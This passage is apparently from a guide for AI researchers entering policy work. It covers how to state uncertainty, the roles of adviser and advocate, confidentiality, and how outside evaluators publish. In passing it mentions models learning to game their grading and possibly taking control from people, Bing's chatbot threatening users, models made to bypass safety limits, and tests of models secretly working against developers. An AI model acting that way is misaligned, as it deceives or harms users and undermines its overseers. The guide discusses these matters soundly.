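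| Wishful extrapolation | An analyst extends a result using assumptions that don't hold up | A model that passes a laboratory test "can" do the same thing in the world |
| Illogical certitude | A logical error produces an unfounded conclusion | Nobody has shown that the model is dangerous, so it is safe |
| Media overreach | Someone publicises an analysis too early or exaggerates it | A press release comes out before the researchers have finished checking the result |

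Manski argues that researchers overstate their certainty because the scientific community rewards strong new findings and the public rewards simple analyses that lead to a clear recommendation. In *The Lure of Incredible Certitude* (2018), he recalls presenting early work on range estimates at a 1988 conference, where a fellow economist objected that clients need a single figure.

Congress is also used to single figures. In March 2017, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a Republican health bill would reduce federal deficits by $337 billion over ten years. It said the estimate was uncertain but gave no range. A former director of the office told Manski that he expected Congress to be highly displeased if the office included uncertainty in its official predictions. Manski proposes that the office publish a low and a high figure for each bill. He concludes that helping people coordinate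 around one agreed number, even a fragile one, could justify false precision in a few limited settings at most.

His most recent example is closer to the position of an AI researcher who has found a danger. In *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy*, Manski (2026) compares two American reports from 2025. One, written for the Department of Energy by five scientists known for contrarian views, stressed the cost of cutting emissions and played down the damage from warming. Sixteen researchers wrote the other for the National Academies. They concluded that greenhouse gases harm Americans' health and welfare, but didn't discuss what cutting emissions would cost. They had been asked only whether the gases were a danger, but the answer isn't enough to decide how strict a regulation should be. Manski points out that weighing costs against damage is outside earth scientists' field.

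Similarly, a researcher who shows that a model can do something dangerous hasn't shown that a particular rule is worth its cost. If she reports only the danger and a trade association reports only the cost, the staffer has two confident documents and no way to compare them. One side may still have much better evidence, in which case splitting the difference would be another unsupported claim. Manski's comparison doesn't imply that both sides are equally likely to be right.

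### What admitting uncertainty costs

If experts say how large their doubt is, experiments mostly don't support the claim that admitting it makes people stop trusting them. That claim is the usual defence of giving a single firm number.

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports the best-known tests, five experiments with 5,780 people in total. In the first, some participants read that Britain had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group got no range, only a statement that there was some uncertainty and the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. Other participants read similar texts about India's tigers or global warming.

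Across the four online experiments, adding a range reduced trust in the source by a negligible 0.03 standard deviations. The vague sentence reduced it by 0.21, which is conventionally considered a small effect. Trust in the number itself fell more, by 0.15 with the range and 0.55 with the vague sentence. Some of that drop is reasonable, since an uncertain number deserves less trust than a certain one. Adding the word "estimated" didn't reduce trust, but it also didn't make readers see the number as less certain.

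The fifth experiment ran on the live BBC News website with 1,531 readers. Some saw an unemployment rate of 3.9 percent, and others saw the same rate followed by "between 3.7% and 4.1%". Readers who saw the range thought the figure was less certain, but they trusted it, and the statisticians behind it, about as much as the others did.

Later work has broadly confirmed the pattern. For *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023), Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues surveyed 10,519 people in 12 countries about COVID-19 statistics and again found that giving a range didn't detectably reduce trust in the source. A second study, of 2,309 people in Britain, is more relevant to AI because it included a forecast. Some participants read that deaths in the coming week would average about 591 a day, with a range from 371 to 1,081. Despite the wide range, they trusted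 the forecast and its makers about as much as people who saw only the average. Kerr and colleagues advise against replacing a known range with a general remark that "there is some uncertainty".

*The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 experiments and found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source. Individually, 23 of the 28 found no effect. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) pooled 43 articles and found that the kind of uncertainty matters a little. Admitting a gap in knowledge raised credibility by 0.09 standard deviations, while reporting that experts disagree lowered it by 0.12. The second result is awkward for AI policy, where experts disagree about a lot, but it's still better for an official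 to hear about the disagreement from the researcher than from an opposing lobbyist.

A firm statement damages trust when it turns out to be wrong. In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) asked 328 British adults to imagine a government announcement about a new vaccine. Half read that it was 60 percent effective. The rest read that it was between 50 and 70 percent effective and that the data didn't allow a more precise estimate. Both groups trusted the speaker equally at first. Then everyone read that, according to the best research, the figure was nearer 40 percent. Trust fell in both groups, but it fell further among those who had read the single figure, ending 0.34 standard deviations below the other group's.

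The true figure was outside the careful speaker's range too, so that speaker was also wrong but lost less trust. The careful announcement differed in other ways, such as saying that restrictions "may" end rather than that they will, so we can't credit the range alone for the smaller loss. *When evidence changes*, by Dries, McDowell and colleagues, reports a similar experiment with 800 people, in which admitting uncertainty also reduced the loss of trust when new data overturned a health authority's statement.

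All of these results come from members of the public, and most of the experiments in the 2026 review used made-up communicators. A staffer deals with the same adviser for years and is more likely to find out when she was wrong, so false confidence probably damages trust in her more than it did for a stranger described in a survey. The experiments also don't show whether a legislator who hears a range is less willing to sponsor a bill, or how much an opponent can gain by saying "even its supporters admit they don't know".

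García Martínez drew a similar conclusion from her briefings in the British Parliament. She recommends competence over confidence, because lawmakers constantly meet people trying to influence them, and a confident manner is easy to put on and "often suspect". In her account, a competent adviser knows her subject in detail, says how sure she is of each claim, and warns the listener when a question falls outside her field. Such a warning would have dealt with the question about China.

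### The opposite mistake

A researcher who takes all this to heart can easily become too cautious to be useful. According to *Communicating Uncertainty* in Issues in Science and Technology, expert advice can do harm if it is "so hesitant that other, overstated claims push it aside". An official has to decide anyway, and if the researcher will say only that the number of companies is highly uncertain, the memo will use someone else's estimate.

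*Dealing with uncertainties in environmental burden of disease assessment* (2009) argues that a lengthy report on every possible uncertainty doesn't help policymakers either, and that scientists should work out which uncertainties matter for the decision. With the draft definition, if the agency could supervise 200 companies with its present staff, it makes little difference whether the bill covers 15 or 120, and the researcher can say firmly that the agency could cope. If it could supervise only 50, the range is the most important thing she has to report and belongs in the first line.

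Forecasts that sound cautious can also be wrong. An adviser who tells an official that AI will probably improve slowly is making a forecast, which needs evidence like any other. If her evidence is consistent with both slow and fast progress, she should give the official a range that includes both. Otherwise, an office that relied on her may be unprepared if progress is fast.

### Should policy wait for evidence?

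The same dispute arises over what governments should do. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he said that regulation had to be based on empirical evidence. Martin Casado, of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, has argued for relying on existing rules until researchers understand what risks AI adds to those of ordinary computers. Seventeen researchers wrote in 2024 that if policymakers want "highly committal" policy, the evidence for the risks should meet a high standard.

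Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that this standard can prevent governments from ever getting the evidence. Companies hold much of it and choose what to release. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, for example, the company never published a report on what went wrong. Some harms are also hard to measure in a laboratory, and there is no record of a new kind of accident until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger launched successfully nine times before the launch that destroyed it. Casper and colleagues also describe how the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more research to delay regulation for years. Casper and colleagues add that five of the seventeen researchers had company ties that their article didn't disclose, though it later carried a general note that some affiliations were missing.

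Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, as a ban on an ingredient does for food. Process regulation governs how developers carry out their work, as a requirement to print nutrition facts does for food companies. Casper and colleagues accept that poor understanding of AI can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they argue that it is a reason to pass a process rule now, because the rule will produce the missing information. They list 15 such measures, including government registration of the most advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection.

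The argument is strong for cheap reporting duties and weaker for the costlier ones. An independent assessment can take months and require access to a company's most valuable secrets, and Wiener had to drop audits from SB 53 even though they count as a process rule under this definition. Casper and colleagues also call the risk that a registration rule burdens some companies by accident "practically negligible". They may be right, but they don't estimate what the rule would cost those companies, and a trade association would ask for that figure.

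The two camps differ less in practice than in their slogans. The seventeen also called for incident reporting and a registry, although they didn't say what regulators should do about either. One of them, Fei-Fei Li, then helped lead the working group behind SB 53, a law that consists mostly of process rules.

A researcher can be unsure of a finding and still make a firm recommendation. For example, she can say "We don't know how often this happens, so companies should have to report it when it does" without exaggerating the danger.

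### A strong belief, stated as one

Suppose a researcher tells an official, "I think there is a high risk that AI systems will take control away from people within ten years." Her reason is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, so a model may learn to game the grading.

She has not overclaimed, though some officials will hear this as an extreme overclaim. She began with "I think", so the official knows that this is one expert's judgement. She also set a time limit and gave a reason that other researchers can examine. Whether a claim is an overclaim doesn't depend on how alarming it is. "Research shows that AI will take over within ten years" would be an overclaim because no study shows that. "Experts agree that a takeover is likely" would also be an overclaim, because experts don't agree on that.

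The word "high" is too vague. One listener could take it to mean 10 percent, which is very high for a catastrophe, and another could take it to mean 60 percent. People interpret such words differently, and earlier research found that they take the same phrase to mean a greater probability when the outcome is severe, according to *Communicating the uncertainty in estimated greenhouse gas emissions from agriculture* (2015). The paper recommends printing the number next to the word. A number also makes it easier to judge the speaker later. If "high" meant 30 percent, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would see nothing happen seven times out of ten.

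A researcher should give her own probability and say what it is based on. She shouldn't cut "I think" from the brief to save two words. Whether to soften a belief because officials dislike hearing it is a separate question, since an accurately stated belief can still be unwelcome.

### Honest brokers and issue advocates

A researcher's role determines how much of her own opinion belongs in a brief. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. described two of the main roles in his 2007 book *The Honest Broker*. An honest broker sets out the options and their probable effects so that an official can choose, while an issue advocate argues for one option.

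An honest broker may say that one option is cheaper or that another rests on a single weak study, but she should not leave out a workable option because she dislikes it. If a committee asks her what to do about stolen model weights, her memo should include stricter reporting, mandatory security standards and doing nothing for a year, even if she thinks doing nothing is foolish. The role suits a fellow in a congressional office or an analyst in a research agency, because the elected member makes the choice. It is hard to play perfectly because somebody has to decide which options are workable, and a group with different views will probably do that better than one person.

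An issue advocate is freer to lead with her best argument, choose examples that suit her listener and leave the other side to make its own case. CAIP's staff were advocates and said so. But an advocate still shouldn't state a finding more firmly than the evidence allows or hide a result that she knows points the other way. If an official asks for the best argument against her bill, she should give it.

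Researchers do damage when they argue for a policy while claiming only to report the science. Manski calls one form of this conflating science and advocacy, and it works because the official thinks she is dealing with a neutral broker. Smith and Cairney explain why science and advocacy are easy to confuse. Evidence reduces uncertainty but doesn't tell anyone what to do, so a recommendation always depends partly on values. "This model can find security flaws faster than our experts" is a finding, but "so the government should license it" also depends on how much one minds slowing down the companies.

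Researchers sometimes avoid making recommendations because they fear losing credibility. One randomised trial, *Using Normative Language When Describing Scientific Findings* (2023), suggests that they worry too much. It found no detectable difference in trust in the scientist or the research when a post about a scientific finding included language about what people ought to do, and average trust in science and scientists was 3.72 in both groups. Endorsing a candidate is riskier. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (2023) found that Trump supporters rated American scientists as less well informed and less impartial after learning that the journal had endorsed Joe Biden for president, while Biden supporters' ratings barely moved. The effect on scientists in general was small, but it occurred even though the endorsement came from a journal and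 not from them. A researcher can probably recommend a reporting rule without losing much trust, but it would be unwise to endorse a candidate alongside it.

### One test result, written three ways

GPQA is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Salaudeen and colleagues report that even experts with PhDs get only 65 percent of them right. Suppose a new model answers 403 correctly, or 90 percent, and a researcher has to tell a legislator who worries about biological weapons. She could write:

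> AI is now a better scientist than most people with PhDs, and it can help anyone build a biological weapon.

This is an overclaim twice over. The test didn't involve doing any science, and it had nothing to do with weapons. A company's lobbyist could point out both in a minute, and the legislator who had repeated the sentence would remember who gave it to her. After a bad experience of that kind, the researcher might write this instead:

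> Preliminary results on one benchmark may suggest improved performance on certain science questions, although the implications remain uncertain and more research is needed.

Nobody could prove this wrong, and nobody could use it either. It leaves out the score, and it would have been just as true of a model that got half the questions wrong. A better version keeps the result and its main limit in the same sentence, so that a staffer can't easily copy one without the other:

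> This model scored 90 percent on a science exam where experts with PhDs score about 65, but nobody has tested whether it helps a beginner in a laboratory.

The legislator can say that aloud. The brief needs two more sentences for anyone who asks. One gives the inference and labels it as a judgement: "We think there is about a 70 percent chance that the model would give a beginner better laboratory advice than a search engine would." The other gives the evidence that would change the researcher's mind: "We would drop that view if, in a supervised trial on a harmless task, beginners using the model did no better than beginners using a search engine, and we would trust the score less if the exam questions had been in the model's training data."

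Researchers can decide how certain to sound by asking three questions that Salaudeen and colleagues suggest officials ask about any claim: what is being claimed, what the test measured, and whether the two match. In their assessment, a high GPQA score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. More evidence is needed to show that it can answer such questions in other sciences, or without a list of answers to choose from. The score gives little support to claims about general reasoning.

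A technical researcher might want to add a confidence interval, which would be accurate but not very useful here. The standard error of the score is the square root of 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 448, or about 1.4 percentage points, so the 95 percent range runs from roughly 87 to 93. That range accounts only for chance in which questions were on the exam. Manski distinguishes this kind of imprecision, which shrinks as a sample grows, from problems that remain however large the sample gets. With ten thousand more multiple-choice questions, the range would be much narrower, but we still wouldn't know how a beginner would do in a lab.

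The legislator will probably then ask what she should do. An honest broker could offer her a choice between waiting, paying a government institute to run the beginner trial, and making the developer run it and report the result. An advocate could just ask for the last option. Either could do this without claiming to know how the trial would turn out.

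## What should a researcher keep confidential?

The legislator may well ask the researcher to help design the beginner trial. Within a month, the researcher would know which company had agreed to take part, how its unreleased model had scored, and which committee members the staffer expected to object. In her old job, she would have put most of this in a shared document and invited comments.

Sharing work openly serves technical researchers well before they move into policy. Posting a draft early establishes who had an idea first and lets strangers find errors before a reviewer does. Other groups cite data and code that they can reuse. Researchers also share unfinished ideas in public, because their colleagues can tell a working note from a conclusion and usually respect someone who changes her mind. The worst that normally happens to a researcher who shares too much is that a rival publishes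 first.

In policy work, revealing confidential information often harms other people. A staffer who admitted that her boss was undecided may have to explain how a trade association found out. If an opposing lobbyist reads the security researcher's list of fallbacks for the amendment on stolen model weights, negotiations will start from the last one. A friend at an AI company may lose his job. The researcher can also hurt her own prospects, since US security clearance guidelines treat mishandling either government secrets or a company's proprietary information as a concern. Nobody can take back a dangerous technical detail once it is online.

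### Two cases at OpenAI

Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, was on OpenAI's board when she co-wrote a 2023 paper about how companies and governments signal their intentions on AI. That November, the New York Times reported that Sam Altman had complained to her that the paper seemed to criticise OpenAI's approach to safety and praise Anthropic's. He told colleagues that any criticism from a board member carried a lot of weight, and senior people at the company discussed whether she should be removed. Toner defended the paper as academic analysis. The board then removed Altman for what it described as a lack of candour. He returned within days, and Toner left the board.

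The dispute over the paper was only one part of that fight, and she hadn't revealed a secret. She ran into trouble because she was both an academic and a company director. An academic can compare two companies in print without much objection, but readers could take the same comparison as a director's verdict on her own company.

In a more recent dispute, OpenAI fired three members of its safety team around the start of October 2026. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of a hack involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI had asked METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of advanced AI, to audit the incident, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. He said OpenAI told him, verbally but not in writing, that it was firing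 him over the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. The third, Jasmine Wang, said OpenAI told her it was firing her for accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting and hadn't removed it when she asked.

OpenAI disputes this account. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* quotes its statement that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, which it did not link to METR. It hasn't disclosed the details, so an outsider can't tell who is right. The three feared that OpenAI would use the firings to justify ending its work with METR. In November, the company signed a new agreement with METR and three other assessors. Anyone in Korbak's position would still be safer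 with a written list of what they may tell an assessor, approved by someone with the authority to do so.

### Who can release what

The person who shares something in a private conversation decides what the researcher may repeat. Permission to use a fact doesn't include permission to say where it came from. Researchers can easily reveal a source by accident. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) lists some common slips, such as putting a sensitive name in the title of a calendar event, which then appears on the display outside the meeting room. Another is confirming that one *doesn't* have access to something. If a researcher denies working with four companies but declines to comment on a fifth, people can infer that she works with the fifth.

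Unpublished bill text belongs to the office drafting it. Some of the staffers Akash met in 2023 later sent him their offices' drafts, which they would be unlikely to have done if they expected him to post them on a forum. A draft may contain a placeholder penalty, or a provision the sponsor included to give up in negotiations. If the researcher needs a colleague's opinion on a definition, she can ask the office first, or ask the colleague a general question that doesn't reveal the wording. Earlier drafts stay confidential even after the sponsor introduces the bill and its text becomes public.

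Companies control their secrets mostly through contracts, but the law makes exceptions. Federal trade-secret law protects someone who discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of the law. SB 53 protects some employees who report serious safety risks. Neither law protects a post on social media, and anyone planning to rely on either should see a lawyer first.

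METR, which companies often trust with unreleased models, sorts its information into six levels, from public to internally siloed, and marks each document and chat channel with its level. The system covers policy work and funding as well as models. Each unreleased model gets an animal codename, which staff use even when both people in a conversation know which model it refers to. New employees practise answering awkward questions. METR also warns staff against forecasting on public prediction markets about anything it may have inside knowledge of, an easy mistake for researchers who like to put numbers on their beliefs.

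The government decides when to declassify its secrets, normally through the agency that classified them. People with clearances sign agreements that bind them for life, and some must submit their writing for review before publication. Leaking a secret to a newspaper doesn't declassify it, so people with clearances still can't confirm the story.

Most newcomers will deal with people who have seen classified information but won't see it themselves. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* reports that the two companies gave separate classified briefings to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee. At the time, Anthropic was withholding its model Mythos Preview from public release because the model could quickly find and exploit serious security flaws. A committee aide told Axios that the briefings had taken place and what they broadly covered. Disclosing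 that was up to the aide and the committee. If a researcher without a clearance later asks a staffer whether either company mentioned a particular flaw, even answering "no" could reveal too much.

Someone who finds something technically hazardous, such as a new way around a model's safeguards, usually has to decide whether to keep it confidential, ideally together with the developer, because nobody clearly owns such a finding. The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, a nonprofit lab that evaluates AI systems, separates security vulnerabilities from behavioral flaws. A security vulnerability must be clearly defined, be widely seen as undesirable, have a specific and feasible technical fix, and be something malicious people could soon use to do real harm. Transluce tells the developer about these before the public. Most of what Transluce studies counts as a behavioral flaw, such as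 a pattern that makes a model less reliable. It keeps its freedom to publish research on flaws, partly because publicity gives developers a reason to fix them.

Telling the developer first makes most sense when the developer can fix the problem. A finding about biology may have no fix, and waiting 90 days to publish it won't make it safer. In that case, the researcher should take it to a government body or a biosecurity specialist and leave the method out of anything she publishes, permanently if necessary.

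Officials rarely need to know the method. According to Axios, members of the same House committee watched a demonstration of AI models manipulated to bypass their safety limits. Afterward, one of them, August Pfluger of Texas, called the models "very scary" and said they needed guardrails.

### On the record, on background and other terms

People in policy use a few standard terms to say how a listener may use information. The terms for journalists below follow the Associated Press's definitions. People use "background" loosely, though, so it is safer to add a plain sentence such as "you can use this, but don't say it came from me".

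| Term | What the listener may do | A common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| On the record | Quote the speaker by name | Forgetting that this is the default with a journalist |
| On background | Use the information and describe the speaker only as agreed, for example "a committee aide" | Agreeing to a description that fits only one person |
| Deep background | Use the information without attributing it to anyone | Thinking that the information won't appear |
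| Off the record | Not publish it, though a journalist may look for the same fact elsewhere | Saying "that was off the record" afterwards |
| Chatham House Rule | Use what people said, without revealing who said it, their employer or who else attended | Posting a photograph of the panel |
| Embargo | Read the material now and publish only after an agreed time | Emailing a paper marked "embargoed" to someone who hasn't agreed to wait |

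The Chatham House Rule exists so that people can use what they heard in a meeting, but newcomers often mistake it for a promise of secrecy. If a meeting has to stay secret, the host should say so.

Both sides have to agree to these terms before anyone speaks. The terms are mostly customs, and a person who breaks one is more likely to lose a source than to be successfully sued. A meeting with a staffer has no default terms, so the researcher should assume that the staffer will repeat everything to her boss, and should ask before repeating anything the staffer says.

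### Emails that anyone can request

None of these agreements overrides a public-records law. Under the US Freedom of Information Act, anyone can ask a federal agency for its records, including emails it has received. The agency can withhold classified material, trade secrets and some personal information. It can also withhold internal deliberations, but that exemption mainly covers discussions inside government, so an outsider's unsolicited email to a NIST official may have no protection.

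The US Freedom of Information Act doesn't apply to Congress, so people can't use it to request an email sent to a House staffer unless the staffer forwards it to a federal agency. States have their own public records laws, and many of these cover public universities, so a professor at one may have to search her inbox to answer a stranger's request. In Britain, the equivalent law covers government departments but not individual MPs.

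In a well-known example from virology, Kristian Andersen emailed Anthony Fauci, who ran the government's infectious disease institute, on January 31, 2020, to say that some features of the new coronavirus potentially looked engineered. In mid-March, he and four colleagues published a paper concluding that the virus was not a laboratory construct. BuzzFeed News and The Washington Post obtained Fauci's emails through records requests in 2021, and critics presented the change of mind as evidence of a cover-up. Andersen told The New York Times that he had changed his view as he analysed more data. A House subcommittee questioned him about it in 2023.

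Whatever one thinks of the paper's conclusion, the email was a tentative early message like those scientists send each other every day. It caused trouble because it went to an official and strangers read it a year later without the surrounding conversations. A researcher who writes to an agency should include the date and her degree of confidence in the email itself. If she later changes her mind, she should send a second email explaining why. She can discuss half-formed ideas by phone. She shouldn't ask an official to switch to a private account, since the law may cover those messages too and the request would look terrible if it became public.

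### Publishing under negotiated terms

AI companies have started to show outside assessors much more than they publish, under agreements that settle beforehand who controls the report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came from a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. None of the four could veto the public report, but each could leave the pilot silently before approving any of its non-public information for release. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

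METR acknowledged that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. It also said that, because its work depends on good relations with the companies, it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and dropped some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. One reader commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

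A company's formal power to redact a review doesn't predict very well how much it will remove. Anthropic could veto METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) or cut any part of it, but it cut nothing. Sixteen days later, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

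The most likely reason for the difference is that METR's October reviewers saw only the company's internal risk report, while its November assessment drew on much deeper access. An assessor who asks for a company's most valuable secrets will learn more but will be able to publish a smaller share of it.

METR could still share its highest-level conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement of it. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outside experts would want to debate evidence like that.

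In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire, whose staff will work inside the company. The assessors can publish, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays, and the details vary by agreement. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work for which OpenAI pays only the running costs. Transluce has editorial control of its report, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the complete report. Transluce will also report what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

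Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers, has six people at OpenAI for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms of the arrangement. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to an employee only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its own work "meta-transparency" and describes it as an essential part of the deal.

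NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the program falls far short of the employee-like access Altman promised. Mowshowitz agrees, but he is glad OpenAI is offering the program at all, since nobody forced the company to.

The right to say that something is missing is probably the last one a researcher should give up when negotiating her own agreement. If a company removes a paragraph, her report is incomplete, but if she can't disclose the removal, the report may also mislead people under her name.

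### The case against secrecy

After his meetings in Washington, Akash thought that people in AI policy kept too much to themselves. He found it hard to coordinate with people whose views he didn't know, and he thought the community should be slower to praise anyone who hadn't taken a public position. He found track records hard to judge, partly because some information was secret and partly because good relationships with important people may never lead to anything. He worried that money and power would go to people who build influence without using it. He also thought that outsiders overestimated how much was happening in private. There were a few "sort-of-secret things", but he doubted that anyone was taking care of the problem.

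Funders have the same difficulty. Green-Lowe could tell donors that three offices had accepted CAIP's edits, but without names they couldn't ask those offices whether the edits mattered. A research group applying for the same money can at least attach its papers. The former staff member who wrote about CAIP's closure thought much advocacy has to stay private and that this makes it hard to evaluate. He offered to connect donors giving $100,000 or more with someone who could advise them, but made no such offer to smaller donors.

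Much of Akash's complaint, however, is about things that nobody asked the researcher to keep secret. She can publish her opinion of licensing, the bills she supports and her forecasts without repeating anything a staffer told her. People who cite confidentiality to explain why they have no public views usually want to keep their own options open, which may be sensible but is a different reason.

An advocate who keeps confidences will find it harder to show evidence of her influence. She can ask an office whether a funder may call it in confidence. She can write a dated note of what she expects a meeting to achieve, and show it once the relevant bill is public. She can also publish her failures, which usually involve fewer secrets. These steps don't fully solve the problem, because she still chooses which offices the funder calls.

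### One memo

The security researcher has now written a memo supporting her amendment on reporting stolen model weights. She plans to send it to a staffer on the California Assembly's privacy committee and to the Office of Emergency Services, which would receive the reports. She also wants to post it online. The draft contains:

- the argument and the proposed wording
- an estimate of how many incidents companies would report each year, based on talks with three heads of security who spoke on background
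- her own estimate that there is a 20 percent chance of someone copying a leading model's weights in the next two years
- her fallbacks, and a lower penalty from a draft that the sponsor's office sent her
- a weakness she found in software that several companies use to store weights
- an attempted theft at one company, which a friend who works there described over dinner.

She can publish the first three. The argument and the wording are hers, though she should warn the sponsor's office before posting them in case it wants to announce the amendment itself. Her sources agreed to be described as "people who run security at AI companies", so she can use their figures. But only one expected hundreds of incidents a year, and his competitors might guess who he is, so she gives the overall range without saying how many people gave each answer. An opponent may well quote her 20 percent figure as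 scaremongering. She includes it anyway and explains her reasoning, because the figure is the main reason she wants the amendment.

A researcher should send the Office of Emergency Services only this public version. The office is a state agency, so a company's lawyer could request the memo under California's public-records law. SB 53's exemption for incident reports doesn't cover a researcher's correspondence.

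The researcher should give the fallbacks and the lower penalty only to the sponsor's office, preferably by phone. The committee staffer works for different people, and the sponsor should decide when those people learn what she would settle for.

A researcher who finds a security weakness in software reports it to the people who maintain the software. She privately tells a policy staffer that she has found a weakness, that the maintainers know about it, and when they expect to fix it, but not how it works. Once companies have installed the fix, she can publish a description if it would no longer help a thief.

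The friend's story is the most persuasive part of the memo, but she has to take it out. She can't verify it, and removing the company's name wouldn't protect him, because the company knows how few people were aware of the attempt. She can tell him that SB 53 may protect him if his job involves managing safety risks, and suggest that he talk to a lawyer about reporting it himself. He may decide not to, in which case she will have to send the memo without the story.

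## How should a newcomer read feedback, and when is adapting a mistake?

A security researcher sends a committee staffer a memo on stolen model weights, and the staffer replies the same afternoon, "This is super helpful, thank you!" A friend at a think tank then tells her that no legislator will take up the subject. She has to decide from these two responses whether to carry on, rewrite the proposal or drop it.

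A newcomer from research is used to knowing roughly how seriously to take feedback, because a reviewer who dislikes a paper says so and usually explains why. Officials seldom do either, so their comments are harder to interpret.

### Why reactions mislead

Officials have good reasons to be polite to everyone. A visitor may be a constituent or become useful next year, and being pleasant takes almost no effort. Akash realised that no staffer was going to tell him he had wasted their time or left them with a worse impression of AI safety. García Martínez found British parliamentarians just as unlikely to call an idea stupid. Garg told Schneider that the meetings officials hold to show concern look the same as the ones where they decide something.

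One or two unanswered emails are also very weak evidence that an official isn't interested. García Martínez thinks that getting an answer from a parliamentarian often depends on being at the top of the inbox at the right moment. She followed up relentlessly, and nobody got angry with her. Some even thanked her.

Results would be better evidence, but they can take years. In 2023, Akash was describing a licensing regime for advanced AI to congressional staffers. In December 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described three serious bills on frontier AI, including one from Senator Adam Schiff that would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. During the three and a half years in between, models became more capable and other people held hundreds of meetings, so Akash's meetings may have helped a little or not at all.

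Several causes can also act within a few days. On November 30, 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point". Self (2026) reports in *Burnham* that the prime minister had talked to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days earlier. The government's AI Security Institute had sent him a letter about the growing risks, and he believed AI tools had enabled a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions. Campaigners had also been briefing parliamentarians for two years. Any of them could claim some credit for the speech, and the claim would be very hard to prove or disprove.

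### Signals that cost something

An official's reaction is informative if someone who didn't mean it would be unlikely to bother. A compliment fails this test, but an introduction is more informative because the official is risking some of her own reputation on the newcomer. If she shares an unpublished draft, she risks a leak. If she supports a measure in public, she may have to defend it to colleagues and constituents. A second request for help takes her time and suggests that the first answer was useful.

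Some signs of interest are stronger evidence than others. Passing a visitor on to a junior colleague can be a polite way to get rid of them, but an introduction to the member of Congress rarely is. García Martínez brings press articles to her meetings, and parliamentarians often ask to keep them, which is encouraging but takes little effort. She also notices when listeners write something down, which helps her work out which of her points interest them, though it doesn't mean they agree.

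A security researcher who sends a staffer a memo about an amendment learns very little from a thank-you note. It is a much better sign if the staffer writes again to ask whether the amendment would cover a cloud provider. The researcher can also ask for something small, such as the name of a colleague who should see the memo. She will probably learn more from whether the staffer gives her a name than from asking what the staffer thought of the memo.

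### Akash's meetings in Washington

Akash Wasil was working at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, on a response to a government request for comments about AI accountability. He wanted to ask policymakers what they thought of his ideas, and first consulted 10 to 20 people in AI governance about whether he should. Most of them had never spoken to a congressional staffer. Many thought talking to policymakers was important but couldn't say whether he should do it. Several encouraged him, and one fairly prominent person explicitly told him not to.

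He went in May and June 2023. He emailed technology staffers he had never met and held about 50 to 70 meetings, mostly with legislative assistants and correspondents. Many found the risk of extinction plausible, and some were already worried about it, although he had half expected them to dismiss it as science fiction. They were also grateful to have someone explain what a large language model was.

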